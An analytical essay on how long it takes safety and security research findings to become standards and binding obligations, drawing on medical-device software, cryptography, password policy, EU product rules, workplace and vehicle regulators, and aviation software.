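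Suppose a company sells a program that detects collapsed lungs on adults' chest X-rays, and the FDA has cleared it for two makes of scanner. The company plans to retrain it for a third make. Its plan reserves 300 X-rays of collapsed lungs from the new scanner for testing, and the developers may not train the program on them. They may release the new version only if the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate lies entirely above 90%. They must also test for false alarms on healthy lungs, and repeat the original tests on the two older scanners in case retraining has made the program worse on them.

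If the program finds 282 of the 300 collapsed lungs, its detection rate is 94% and the interval starts at about 90.7%. If it also passes the other tests, the company can release it without a new application. If it finds 276, the rate is 92%, but the interval starts at about 88%, so the company must keep the old version. Using the program to detect pneumonia would need a new application whatever the results, because the plan doesn't cover it.

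The spending act that created the cybersecurity duty also gave FDA explicit authority to approve predetermined change control plans, though FDA had already accepted some, according to *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* (Al-Faruque, 2026). FDA published draft guidance for AI software in April 2023 and the final text, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), on 4 December 2024. It issued a new version in August 2025. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) describes that version as also covering labelling, quality systems and the changes that still need a new submission. By August 2026 the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) had finalised its own document on how to adopt such plans.

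Dabek and colleagues looked at AI devices between 2023 and 2025 and found that most manufacturers weren't using a predetermined change control plan (Eglovitch, 2026, *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*). They called this a missed opportunity to improve the devices. That may be right, but a plan is useful only to a company that can predict its next changes and specify how to test them, and a company that rarely updates its product has little reason to write one. Final guidance also existed for only about the last year of the study period.

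### Three lags compared

The times below run from the starting date in the first row.

| | Relying on software alone for safety | Attacks on implants | Software that changes after approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting date | Miller's paper, 1987 | Halperin and colleagues, May 2008 | FDA discussion paper, April 2019 |
| FDA guidance | Within about 6 years | 6 years 5 months | 5 years 8 months |
| Act of Congress | About 3 years | 14 years 7 months | 3 years 8 months |
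| Obligation | About 11 years | 14 years 10 months | None, because plans are optional |
| IEC standard | About 9 years for the 1996 supplement, 19 for IEC 62304 | 13 years 7 months, for IEC 81001-5-1 on health software security | None specific to such plans |

The timeline in the last column is misleadingly short. It starts with a regulator's proposal, after researchers and companies had already recognised the problem. It also ends with a permission that companies wanted because it let them avoid repeated applications, much as carmakers wanted a rule that would let them sell Level 3 cars. The cybersecurity provisions, by contrast, gave companies more work.

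Congress enacted both in the same act, although one problem had been public for almost four times as long as the other. Each interval therefore includes the wait for a bill that was certain to pass and had room for a section on medical devices, as well as the time it took to understand the problem and draft a rule. The same is true to some extent of the 1990 law. Without it, FDA couldn't have required design controls, however convincing its recall data were.

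### Guidance in place of a standard

FDA's cybersecurity guidance functioned much like a standard. Seven years before IEC 81001-5-1 came out in December 2021, it set out the evidence manufacturers should submit. It also became more detailed, growing from 7 pages in 2014 to 53 in the 2022 draft, according to Innolitics' *2023 FDA Guidance* (2023). Although the guidance isn't binding, a company that ignores it must find another way to persuade FDA that its device is safe. Bloomberg Government's *FDA Cyber Guidance Sets Priorities for Medical Device Companies* (2026) advises companies to make sure their practices meet FDA's expectations.

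FDA guidance wasn't always faster to revise than a standard, though. FDA issued new drafts in 2018 and 2022 but didn't replace the 2014 text until September 2023, a gap of nine years, which is about as long as IEC took to amend its software standard. Since the new law took effect, FDA has revised the guidance twice more, in June 2025 and February 2026 (FDA, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices*, 2026). Because the duty is now in law, the agency can change its advice on how to meet it without going back to Congress. However long the guidance is, it applies in only one country, and before March 2023 FDA could recommend a list of software components but had no specific law requiring one.

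Regulators have addressed AI in medical devices almost entirely through guidance. The United States has no general binding requirement written for medical devices that use AI. FDA sets conditions for certain types of product, such as programs that sort urgent scans, and many AI devices must meet them, but these conditions depend on the product's purpose, not on whether it uses AI. AI devices must also meet the same design, risk management and cybersecurity requirements as other software. Fewer than half of AI devices in the United States have an approved plan for changes. In the EU, the AI Act will add duties for many AI devices, but the main ones did not yet apply in December 2026.

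## Case history: cryptography, passwords and cybersecurity frameworks

The main lesson of the Therac-25 could date from 1979, 1987 or 1993. Findings in cryptography are usually easier to date, because researchers publish attacks on algorithms and others can check them, sometimes within days. A single agency, NIST, also writes many of the important standards. They bind US federal agencies, and much of the world's software industry follows them voluntarily.

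### The broken hash functions MD5 and SHA-1

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string that serves as its fingerprint. Software that signs a document signs this fingerprint. Two files with the same fingerprint are called a collision. If someone can make a harmless file and a harmful one that collide, a signature on the harmless file is also valid for the harmful one.

Collisions, in which two files have the same fingerprint, always exist, so designers try to make finding one take too much computation to be practical. SHA-1, which NIST standardised in 1995, produces a 160-bit fingerprint. Among k files there are about k²/2 pairs, and each pair has a one in 2¹⁶⁰ chance of matching, so finding a collision by trying random files takes about 2⁸⁰ of them. In February 2005 Xiaoyun Wang and two colleagues announced an attack that needed about 2⁶⁹ steps, 2,048 times fewer. Wang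 and other colleagues had already presented actual collisions for MD5, an older function still in common use, in August 2004.

Acting on these results didn't require a new standard, because NIST had published SHA-1's successors, the SHA-2 family, in 2002. In March 2006, 13 months after the SHA-1 attack, NIST told federal agencies to stop using SHA-1 for signatures as soon as practical, and by the end of 2010 at the latest. It later extended that deadline to the end of 2013. In December 2022, it set the end of 2030 as the date for retiring SHA-1 altogether, almost 26 years after the attack. The danger is smaller than that delay suggests, because many remaining uses of SHA-1 don't depend on collisions being hard to find.

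Outside government, the attack on MD5 changed little at first. Some companies that issue website certificates, which prove to a browser that a site is genuine, were still signing them with MD5 in 2008. That December an international team used about 200 PlayStation 3 consoles to find a collision that let them pose as a certificate issuer, which would have let them impersonate any secure website. The company whose certificates they had exploited stopped using MD5 for new ones the same day, more than four years after the original attack was published. The IETF declared MD5 unacceptable for signatures in 2011. A year later investigators found Flame, espionage software that used an MD5 collision to pass itself off as a Microsoft update.

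Browser makers forced the change from SHA-1. In September 2014 Google announced that Chrome would start warning users about sites with long-lasting SHA-1 certificates. Issuers agreed to stop selling SHA-1 certificates from January 2016, and Chrome rejected them from January 2017, 12 years after the original warning. A month later, researchers at Google and CWI, a Dutch institute, published the first SHA-1 collision, a pair of PDF files that took about 2⁶³ computations to produce.

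### Shor's algorithm and a thirty-year wait

RSA, one of the two main methods for setting up secure connections and signing data, depends on the difficulty of splitting a large number into its prime factors. In 1994 Peter Shor, a mathematician at Bell Labs, showed that a quantum computer could do this quickly.

To factor 15, for example, one divides the powers of 2 by 15. The remainders are 2, 4, 8 and 1, which then repeat, so the pattern has length four. Raising 2 to half that length gives 4, and the numbers on either side of 4 are 3 and 5, the factors of 15. With larger numbers, the two neighbours usually share a factor with the number instead of being its factors. An ordinary computer would take far too long to find the length of the pattern for a number with hundreds of digits, but a large quantum computer could find it efficiently. A variant of the method breaks elliptic-curve cryptography,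 the main alternative to RSA.

NIST published its first general standards for encryption and signatures that should resist such a machine on 13 August 2024, almost 30 years after Shor's paper. Much of that wait was reasonable, because no quantum computer is yet large enough to run the attack on real keys. But it isn't safe to wait until one exists, since someone can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it later. Michele Mosca of the University of Waterloo expressed the problem as an inequality. There is a problem if

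x + y > z

where x is how long the data must stay secret, y is how long it takes to change the encryption, and z is the time until a machine can break the old encryption. If medical records must stay secret for 20 years and a hospital needs ten years to replace its systems, it has to start at least 30 years before the machine arrives.

### What the public competition achieved

NIST chose the new algorithms through an open competition in which anyone could submit a design or try to break the others. NIST's *Workshops and Timeline* gives the dates.

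| Date | Stage | Algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | Call for proposals | None yet |
| December 2017 | First round | 69 |
| January 2019 | Second round | 26 |
| July 2020 | Third round | 7 finalists and 8 alternates |
| July 2022 | NIST's choice | 4 chosen, 4 kept for further study |
| August 2023 | Draft standards | 3 |
| August 2024 | Final standards | 3 |
| March 2025 | Choice of HQC as a further algorithm | 1 |

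Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, trace the argument for publishing every design to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who held in 1883 that a system should remain secure even if the enemy knows how it works. They accept that hiding a good design can make an attacker's job harder, but they object to relying on secrecy because designs that few outsiders examine tend to keep their flaws.

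In 2006, NIST approved a random number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG, which the US National Security Agency (NSA) had promoted. The following year, two Microsoft researchers showed that whoever chose its constants could have kept secret information that let them predict its output. NIST didn't advise against using it until September 2013, after press reports based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, and removed it from the standard in 2015.

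The post-quantum competition took seven years and eight months from call to standards, compared with a little over four years for the one that produced AES, the standard cipher for bulk data. The extra scrutiny proved useful late in the process, when Ward Beullens of IBM Research broke the smallest version of Rainbow, one of the seven finalists, with a weekend of computing on a laptop in February 2022. If NIST had chosen the winners when it named the finalists in July 2020, it could have standardised Rainbow 19 months before the break.

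SIKE got even further in NIST's selection process before it was broken. It let two parties agree on a secret key by taking hidden steps between elliptic curves, and its central idea had been public since 2011. NIST kept it for further study on 5 July 2022. Less than four weeks later, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven released an attack that recovered a key at SIKE's lowest security level in about an hour on a single processor core. The attack needed no quantum computer, and it combined a theorem from 1997 with extra information that SIKE made public so that both sides could reach the same secret.

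These breaks justify the five and a half years before NIST chose its algorithms better than they justify the two years after. NIST spent those two years on drafting, comments and revision, and nobody broke any of the four chosen algorithms during that time. One of them, FALCON, still had no standard in June 2026, according to an updated entry in NIST's *PQC Standardization Process* (2017).

### Deadlines for replacing RSA and elliptic curves

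A standard for a new algorithm doesn't oblige anyone to remove the old one. The White House order *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks*, dated 22 June 2026, requires US civilian agencies to remove the old algorithms from "high value assets" and systems whose failure could do severe damage. *The Next Frontier of Quantum Innovation*, a law firm's summary, says the White House budget office issued the detailed instructions two days later.

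NIST followed on 27 October with its final plan for the older algorithms. Ivezic (2026), in *NIST IR 8547 Final*, reports that NIST will deprecate RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography at all approved key sizes after 2030, meaning people may still use them but accept a risk. NIST will disallow them after 2035, according to EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026). Slides by Regenscheid (2026), a NIST cryptographer, show that a November 2024 draft proposed the same two years, so NIST took 23 months to finalise them.

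| Who | What they must do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers for US national security systems | Buy only quantum-resistant products | From 1 January 2027 |
| Civilian agencies, for their most important systems | Replace the methods that set up keys | End of 2030 |
| The same agencies and systems | Replace digital signatures | End of 2031 |
| Many federal contractors, under a rule not yet made | Comply with NIST's standards, including the new ones | End of 2030 |
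| Anyone bound by NIST's standards | Stop using RSA and elliptic curves | End of 2035 |

Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, says the June order moved the federal deadline from 2035 to 2030. This is roughly right for the most important systems, though they have until 2031 to replace digital signatures. The order sets no date for less important systems. Australia is stricter and plans to complete its whole transition by 2030, according to GSMA's *Post Quantum Government Initiatives by Country and Region*.

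By Mosca's inequality, even the 2030 deadline may be too late. A medical record encrypted with RSA in December 2030 that must stay secret for 20 years is safe only if nobody can break RSA before the end of 2050.

### Weaknesses found by AI in 2026

All these dates depend on guesses about when someone will build a large quantum computer. In 2026, AI models began finding weaknesses in cryptography without using one.

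In July, SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026) reported two results by Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. HAWK is a candidate in a later NIST competition for signature algorithms. The model found a previously unknown symmetry in its design, which made it possible to recover a key in 3 hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server. This worked only against HAWK-256, a reduced version meant as a challenge for researchers. The model also made an attack on a version of AES with seven of its ten rounds 200 to 800 times faster. The attack still needs an impractical amount of data, and neither result affected products in use.

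On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattices, the mathematical structures behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two of the three standards from 2024. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that one paper describes a new quantum attack on both standards. The attack would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations, so no conceivable machine could carry it out. The other three papers support the security of lattice-based encryption. A panel of cryptographers expected researchers to improve the attack and advised combining algorithms that rely on different mathematics. NIST had already chosen HQC, which relies on error-correcting codes, as a backup for ML-KEM in case lattice-based encryption proved vulnerable.

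Two days later, the NSA issued a more urgent warning, advising operators of national security systems to speed up their move to the new standards immediately. Otto's report from that day linked the advice to the lattice papers. Anthropic and OpenAI gave a different reason in a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026). While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice papers and don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies haven't said which algorithms are affected, but *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, as telling people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves is affected.

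Both companies said the threat to the public was not immediate, but they now plan to replace their own encryption in the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now. Amazon, Apple, Google and other large companies also support a faster move in OpenAI's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography*. The NSA issued its warning 36 days after NIST released its final plan, which allows the old algorithms until 2035.

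The replacements were ready because NIST had started early, for a different reason. If it had issued its call three years later, a competition of the same length would have produced the standards in August 2027. So the long competition looks better now than it did in 2023, when it had produced only drafts. SIKE's survival until 2022 was weak evidence that it was secure. The results make surviving years of human scrutiny even weaker evidence, because an AI model can find a symmetry that people have missed. But if models can do much of the attacking, NIST may be able to reach the same confidence in less time.

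### Forced password changes

Some security findings don't need a new algorithm. They only need organisations to stop doing something, which might be expected to take less time.

For decades, many employers made their staff choose new passwords every few months, so that a stolen one would soon stop working. In October 2010 Yinqian Zhang, Fabian Monrose and Michael Reiter of the University of North Carolina tested this policy using more than 7,700 old accounts at their university, which had required the account holders to change passwords every three months. People tended to make small changes, such as replacing a 1 with a 2. Given an old password, the researchers' program could guess the next one within five attempts for 17% of the accounts. With unlimited guesses, it found at least 41% of the new passwords within seconds.

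Forced changes don't help much even if people choose well. Suppose an attacker can try every possible password in a year. Without a change, the attacker is certain to succeed. If the user picks a completely random new password at the start of each of q equal periods, the attacker can try only 1/q of the possibilities in each, so the chance of success over the year is

1 − (1 − 1/q)^q

With four periods, an attacker's chance of guessing the password is 68%, and it never falls below about 63% however often the user changes the password. Sonia Chiasson and Paul van Oorschot, who published this kind of analysis in 2015, concluded that the benefit was minor at best, and doubtful given the drawbacks.

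The British government advised against regular password changes in September 2015, almost five years after the North Carolina study. NIST followed in June 2017, saying that organisations "should not" require them, a term it uses to discourage a practice without forbidding it. In July 2025 it revised the wording to "shall not", so an organisation that requires regular changes does not conform. Both versions require a new password when there is evidence that someone has compromised the old one.

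Other rules still required regular password changes. Companies that accept payment cards must follow PCI DSS, a security standard that the card industry enforces through contracts. Its March 2022 version required a change every 90 days for some accounts protected only by a password, unless the company continuously assessed their security by other means. NIST had discouraged routine changes for almost five years by then. The 90-day rule may have lasted partly because auditors can check it quickly.

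### A framework written in one year

The NIST Cybersecurity Framework took much less time. President Obama ordered it on 12 February 2013 and set a one-year deadline for the final version, which NIST published on 12 February 2014.

NIST managed this mainly by collecting what organisations already did. The order told it to use existing voluntary standards and industry practice as far as possible. NIST asked for comments, held five workshops and arranged the results under five functions: identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. A typical entry gives an outcome, such as keeping an inventory of equipment, and lists existing standards that explain how to achieve it. The framework didn't set a minimum level of security, so companies had less commercial reason to fight over its wording than they did at the IETF, where Simcoe measured such conflict.

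One year is therefore a good estimate of how quickly an agency can organise accepted practice, but not of how quickly it can turn a new finding into a requirement. The advice to keep an inventory was old before 2013. The framework was also voluntary until 11 May 2017, more than three years after publication, when President Trump ordered federal agencies to use it. It remains voluntary for most private companies.

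### Default passwords and the Cyber Resilience Act

Manufacturers of routers, cameras and similar devices used to ship thousands of units with the same password. In December 2010 Ang Cui and Salvatore Stolfo of Columbia University reported finding more than 540,000 devices on the internet that still accepted their factory passwords. In 2016 the Mirai malware used a short list of such passwords to take over hundreds of thousands of devices, which attackers used to knock major websites offline.

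Eliminating universal default passwords was cheap, and the British government put it first in a code of practice in October 2018. ETSI turned the code into a technical specification four months later. A California law has required unique passwords or a forced change at first use since January 2020, and a British law banned universal default passwords in April 2024. A simple finding with an obvious remedy therefore took nine years to become an obligation in California and over 13 in Britain. Regulators acted only after the Mirai botnet appeared, six years after research had described the weakness.

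The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers most products that contain software and can connect to a device or network, though not medical devices, which have their own security rules. Manufacturers must assess risks, ship products with secure default settings and fix vulnerabilities for a stated period. The act came into force in December 2024. Manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities since 11 September 2026, and the main duties apply from 11 December 2027.

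The standards are arriving close to that date. The Commission requested them in February 2025, and the first appeared on 18 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*. That standard sets out general principles for a product's whole life. More than 30 others are still in preparation, including those with detailed requirements for particular products.

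Manufacturers thus have less than 13 months between the first standard and the main duties, and even less time with later standards. Most can assess their own products against the act directly. The delay affects makers of browsers, password managers and routers more, because they may assess their own products only if they follow a harmonised standard or certain alternatives, and otherwise have to pay an outside assessor.

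### Requirements that exist but go unused

Organisations can lack protection because nobody has written the requirement, or because they haven't adopted an existing one. The table shows how long after the research finding it took to write the requirement and make it binding.

| Finding | First text that told people what to do | First date of obligation |
|---|---|---|
| Shor's algorithm, November 1994 | NIST standards, August 2024 (29 years 9 months) | New national security purchases, January 2027 (about 32 years) |
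| Attack on SHA-1, February 2005 | NIST advice, March 2006 (1 year 1 month) | Federal signatures, end of 2013 (8 years 10 months) |
| Forced password changes, October 2010 | British guidance, September 2015 (4 years 11 months) | NIST's "shall not", July 2025 (14 years 9 months) |
| Default passwords, December 2010 | British code of practice, October 2018 (7 years 10 months) | California law, January 2020 (9 years 1 month) |

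People may start using a remedy long after it is standardized, or before. Safer functions than MD5 existed before the 2004 collisions, but they were adopted slowly, which made possible both the forged certificate of 2008 and the Flame malware. Chrome, by contrast, turned on a draft version of ML-KEM by default in April 2024, four months before the standard was published. By December 2026, according to Martin, ML-KEM protected about 70% of the browser traffic reaching Cloudflare, usually in combination with an older algorithm.

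The 70% figure is high because a few companies control both ends of the connection. A browser maker can update most of its users within weeks, and Cloudflare can do the same for the many websites behind it. Some factory controllers can't be updated at all, and the NSA's December advice includes deciding what to do about such equipment. The figure covers only key exchange, and certificates and other signatures need separate changes.

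Slow adoption also seems to explain most of the damage from recent AI-assisted attacks. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in such attacks since September. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), the agency found them faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not novel, and said that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. It can count only the attacks it knows about, which may leave out the most skilful ones. But if the agency is roughly right, new requirements would have stopped few of these attacks, because following existing advice would already have prevented most of them.

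## What made uptake faster or slower across the cases

Eight findings from the case histories have a reasonably clear first public statement and a first standard that reflected them. Seven also have an obligation with a date. In the table, "standard" includes interim documents and NIST publications, but not guidance from other regulators.

| Finding | First public statement | First standard | First obligation | Research to standard | Research to obligation |
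|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designers can't rely on software alone for safety | 1987 | IEC supplement, 1996 | FDA design controls, June 1998 | About 9 years | About 11 years |
| Tests can't establish very low software failure rates | January 1993 | IEC 61508, December 1998 | No single date, because it came through contracts | 5 years 11 months | Unknown |
| A quantum computer could break RSA | November 1994 | NIST standards, August 2024 | National security purchases, January 2027 | 29 years 9 months | About 32 years |
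| SHA-1 is weaker than designed | February 2005 | NIST advice, March 2006 | Federal signatures, end of 2013 | 1 year 1 month | 8 years 10 months |
| Attackers can control implants | May 2008 | IEC 81001-5-1, December 2021 | US law, March 2023 | 13 years 7 months | 14 years 10 months |
| Forced password changes do little good | October 2010 | NIST's "should not", June 2017 | NIST's "shall not", July 2025 | 6 years 8 months | 14 years 9 months |
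| Many devices keep their factory passwords | December 2010 | ETSI specification, February 2019 | California law, January 2020 | 8 years 2 months | 9 years 1 month |
| Driving automation can fail without a fault | 2015 | ISO/PAS 21448, January 2019 | UN Regulation 157, January 2021 | About 3.5 years | About 5.5 years |

The median time from research to standard is about seven and a half years, with a range of one to 30. From research to obligation, the median is 11 years, with a range of about five and a half to 32. Counting regulators' guidance as a standard would lower the first median to about six years. The second would be about 10 years if contracts imposed the 1993 finding on testing quickly, and about 13 if they imposed it late.

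If the seven findings with dated obligations were a random sample of all safety findings, each lag would have an even chance of falling below the true median. The chance of fewer than two falling below it would be (1 + 7)/2⁷, or 6.25%, and the chance of fewer than two falling above it would be the same. The true median would therefore lie between the second-shortest and second-longest lags in seven out of eight such samples. In this sample, those lags are 8 years 10 months and 14 years 10 months.

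But the table covers only findings that were important or embarrassing enough for someone to record their history, and five of the eight concern cybersecurity. Leaving out findings that never led to a rule makes the median too short, while leaving out minor findings that a committee adopted at its next meeting makes it too long. It isn't clear which omission has the larger effect, so the table supports only a rough range of 5 to 15 years for most findings, with some taking decades.

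In five of the seven completed cases, most of the delay came before the standard was issued, and the median wait from standard to obligation was about two years. But the factors that speed up writing a standard may do little to speed up making it binding, and vice versa. NIST issued advice 13 months after the attack on SHA-1, but federal agencies then had almost eight years to comply. The standard on health software security took over 13 years, and the US legal requirement followed 15 months later.

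Six possible causes come up repeatedly in the cases. If each is either present or absent, they can combine in 64 ways, so it's easy to find a combination that fits eight findings, and a good fit proves little. Counterexamples are more informative, and several come from two American regulators with long records of rulemaking, OSHA for workplaces and NHTSA for road vehicles.

### Drafts, tests and the power to decide

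A committee can write quickly if it has something to copy. NIST finished its Cybersecurity Framework in one year because the framework mostly organized existing practice. GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) describes an older and larger example, in which the 1970 law that created OSHA required the agency to adopt existing consensus standards within two years and allowed it to skip public comment. In 2012, hundreds of OSHA's requirements were still based on about 200 such standards. The vast majority had never changed, although workplace machinery had, so the fast start came without any way to keep the rules current.

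A draft saves the time it takes to write one, but people may still disagree with it. The main ideas of IEC 61508 were in a draft by 1990, and the committee still needed another eight and a half years. OSHA's 58 significant standards from 1981 to 2010 took an average of 93 months, including 39 months after the agency had published a proposal. This suggests that having a finished draft on the first day could have saved at most 54 months on average.

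An agreed test also seems to help. Anyone with the right mathematics could check the attack on SHA-1, so NIST didn't have to wait for experts to settle whether it was real. But default passwords are among the easiest flaws to test for, and the first standard against them still took eight years. Driving automation has the shortest lag to an obligation in the table, even though there was no agreed way to show that a search for unknown hazards had gone far enough. Regulators relied partly on audits of the manufacturer's work instead. An easy test can also keep a bad rule in place, as may have happened with the 90-day password change, which auditors could check quickly.

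The third possible cause of faster uptake is a single authority that can decide without a vote of many countries. FDA issued guidance on device security seven years before the IEC standard. But OSHA is also a single authority, and GAO found that OSHA's standards took between 15 months and 19 years. Officials and experts blamed the delays on added procedures, shifting priorities and strict court review.

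The difference may be in how binding the texts were. FDA's guidance was advisory, and NIST's publications bind few organisations outside the federal government. OSHA's standards are mandatory for employers, who can sue to overturn them. So some of the apparent speed of a single authority probably comes from writing texts that few people have to follow. This helps to get a requirement written, but someone still has to make it binding.

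### Accidents, deadlines and costs

The default-password case fits the common view that regulators act after a disaster, since the British code of practice came two years after the Mirai attacks.

Accidents did less to speed up the rule on construction cranes. The Washington Times (2012) reported that several cranes toppled and killed people while the OSHA rule was pending. The fatal crashes of partly automated cars in 2016 and 2018 probably sped up the SOTIF standard by a few months at most. OSHA can issue emergency standards, but according to GAO it hadn't done so since 1983 because it found the required evidence hard to assemble. After holiday crowds crushed a shop worker to death, OSHA cited the employer in 2009 without needing a new standard, because employers already had a general duty to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards. An accident can lead to enforcement quickly where the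 law already contains a broad duty, even if the detailed rule takes years.

Legal deadlines have better statistics behind them. Congress or the courts set time frames for nine of OSHA's 58 standards, and those nine took an average of 55 months. The average for the other 49 follows from the overall figure:

(58 × 93 − 9 × 55) / 49 ≈ 100 months

Deadlines alone don't account for the whole 45-month difference. For at least three of the nine, Congress exempted OSHA from some usual procedures, such as public comment on a proposed rule. Congress and the courts may also have picked subjects on which OSHA had already done much of the work.

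NHTSA's record is much worse. The Congressional Research Service's *NHTSA's Authorities and Rulemaking Process* (2026) counts 22 rules and 19 reports that Congress ordered between 2012 and 2015. By 2022 the agency had finished all 19 reports, including two that met a statutory deadline, but only six of the rules, all late. Congress assigned both kinds of work to the same agency, so the difference suggests that the demands of rulemaking contributed to the delays. NHTSA cited the complex research it needs before a rule can meet the statutory tests. The Press Herald, a Maine newspaper, reported that a rule on warnings for unbuckled rear seat belts missed even deadlines that the agency had promised in federal court.

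These deadlines required an agency to write a rule, and manufacturers had no new duty until it did. The 2022 law on medical device security put the duty in the act itself, so it applied after 90 days without a new FDA rule. This kind of deadline is harder to miss, although legislators can postpone it. It also means companies have to rely on whatever guidance exists when the duty takes effect.

Conflict over costs can slow both the writing of a standard and the step that makes it binding. OSHA officials partly blamed pressure and lawsuits from business groups for their delays, according to The Washington Times, while the groups said OSHA ignored employers' concerns. Carmakers had reason to want the rule for Level 3 lane keeping, and it came more than three years before the rule for Level 2.

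Forced password changes don't fit this explanation. Ending them would have saved almost everyone time, yet the finding took almost 15 years to become an obligation. Habit and old audit checklists were enough to delay it, even without opposition from companies. Simcoe also estimates that commercial conflict delayed internet standards by about eight months, far less than most of the lags in the table.

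### A check against airborne software

These explanations come from the same cases they are supposed to explain. Aviation provides a partial check because none of the standards or obligations in the table is specific to it, although the 1993 finding on testing came partly from research on flight software. Aviation has had its own software standards for more than forty years.

The main standard for aircraft software is DO-178. The American standards body RTCA first published it in January 1982 and develops it jointly with EUROCAE, its European counterpart. The standard sorts software by how much harm its failure could do and sets more objectives for the more dangerous levels. In the 1992 edition, DO-178B, software whose failure could bring down an aircraft had to meet 66 objectives, while software at the lowest level with any requirements had to meet 28, according to *New Challenges In Certification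 For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011). The objectives cover whether developers have implemented the requirements correctly, and other standards cover whether the requirements are safe.

FAA's *Airborne Software Assurance* (2013), a circular from the US aviation regulator, gives the dates of all four editions of DO-178, the airborne software standard. The gaps between editions grew from 3 years 2 months to 7 years 9 months and then to 19 years, with DO-178C published in December 2011. The FAA accepted DO-178B within six weeks of publication but took 19 months to accept DO-178C and its four companion documents. Acceptance doesn't make the standard mandatory, since a company may show that it meets the law in another way, but a company that chooses DO-178C must follow all of the FAA's conditions. Under FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )*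 (2017), a company with sound DO-178B processes can still use them for new software if it meets several conditions.

One of the companion documents covers the use of formal methods in place of some testing. DO-178B mentioned them in 1992 as a possible alternative, but left it entirely to the company to convince the regulator. *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* (Joyce, 2011) reports that Airbus did so for the A380, apparently with some difficulty. Other companies complained that there were "no objective criteria" for judging such a project. A revision committee first met in March 2005, approved the supplement in 2010 and published it with DO-178C. Usable guidance therefore came 19 years after the 1992 mention, and longer after the research itself.

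Rushby explains that replacing a test was hard because an alternative had to serve the intent of the original objective, which DO-178B mostly didn't record. For example, one required type of test checks the code thoroughly, but it also forces developers to write very detailed requirements and exposes code that can never run. A proof that only checked the code would have weakened the standard, perhaps without anyone noticing. The finished supplement still left questions open. NASA expected companies to need further guidance, so in 2012 it commissioned worked examples from Boeing and Rockwell Collins, as NASA's *DO-333 Case Studies* describes.

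The case supports the idea that an agreed test matters, since users complained most about the lack of criteria. It also fits the idea that a single authority can recognise a finished text quickly, although recognition took 19 months for DO-178C. There is less support for the idea that an existing draft speeds up the process, because DO-178C kept most of its predecessor's text and still took almost seven years from the committee's first meeting. Conflict over cost doesn't explain the delay well either, because aircraft companies themselves wanted credit for formal methods and no one was forcing them to use any.

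The revisions also didn't depend on a disaster. When Rushby wrote in 2011, investigators had not attributed any crash in passenger service to a software error. Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in 2018 and 2019, involved software that repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty sensor reading, but the main problem was what the designers had asked the software to do. No legal deadline seems to have applied to the revisions, so this case can't show whether deadlines affect the speed of uptake.

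Aviation committees have much less to copy when writing standards for machine learning. SAE International and EUROCAE set up a joint committee in 2019, which first had to work out why the existing standards couldn't be relied on (SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*). It published that analysis in April 2021 and a taxonomy in December 2024 (slides by SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025). The draft standard, ED-324, went out for comment in August 2025 (EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025), with publication planned for June 2026. The committee's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, now gives a target of 31 December 2026, more than seven years after the work began. An analysis of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, is due six months later.

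The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) used findings from two research projects on neural networks in its April 2021 draft guidance, according to EASA's *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*. That was over four years before the committee's draft went out for comment. Binding rules are taking longer. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that EASA proposed its first AI regulations in November 2025 and had not yet answered the comments by September 2026. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation. As with medical devices, a single regulator could write guidance quickly but needed much longer to create binding requirements.

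### Whether slow standards are better

Some delay is useful. It improved the result of the post-quantum competition, because researchers spent the time attacking the candidates and broke one of the finalists.

Little of OSHA's delay improved its rules. GAO's Revae Moran said the agency would sometimes start on a set of rules, such as those for scaffolding, then put it aside for years to work on something else, The Washington Times reported. OSHA estimated that tightening one of its standards to levels recommended in 1974 would prevent 60 deaths a year. A statement published by the Senate HELP Committee, which deals with labour law, put the total by 2015 at nearly 2,500. That is roughly 60 deaths a year for 41 years, so it assumes that the number of workers at risk stayed about the same, but even half that total would be a lot of deaths to accept for a better-worded rule.

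Delay in adopting a finished standard is especially hard to defend on grounds of quality. SHA-2 was available before the attack on SHA-1. The years that followed gave agencies time to replace old systems, which may have been necessary but didn't improve SHA-2.

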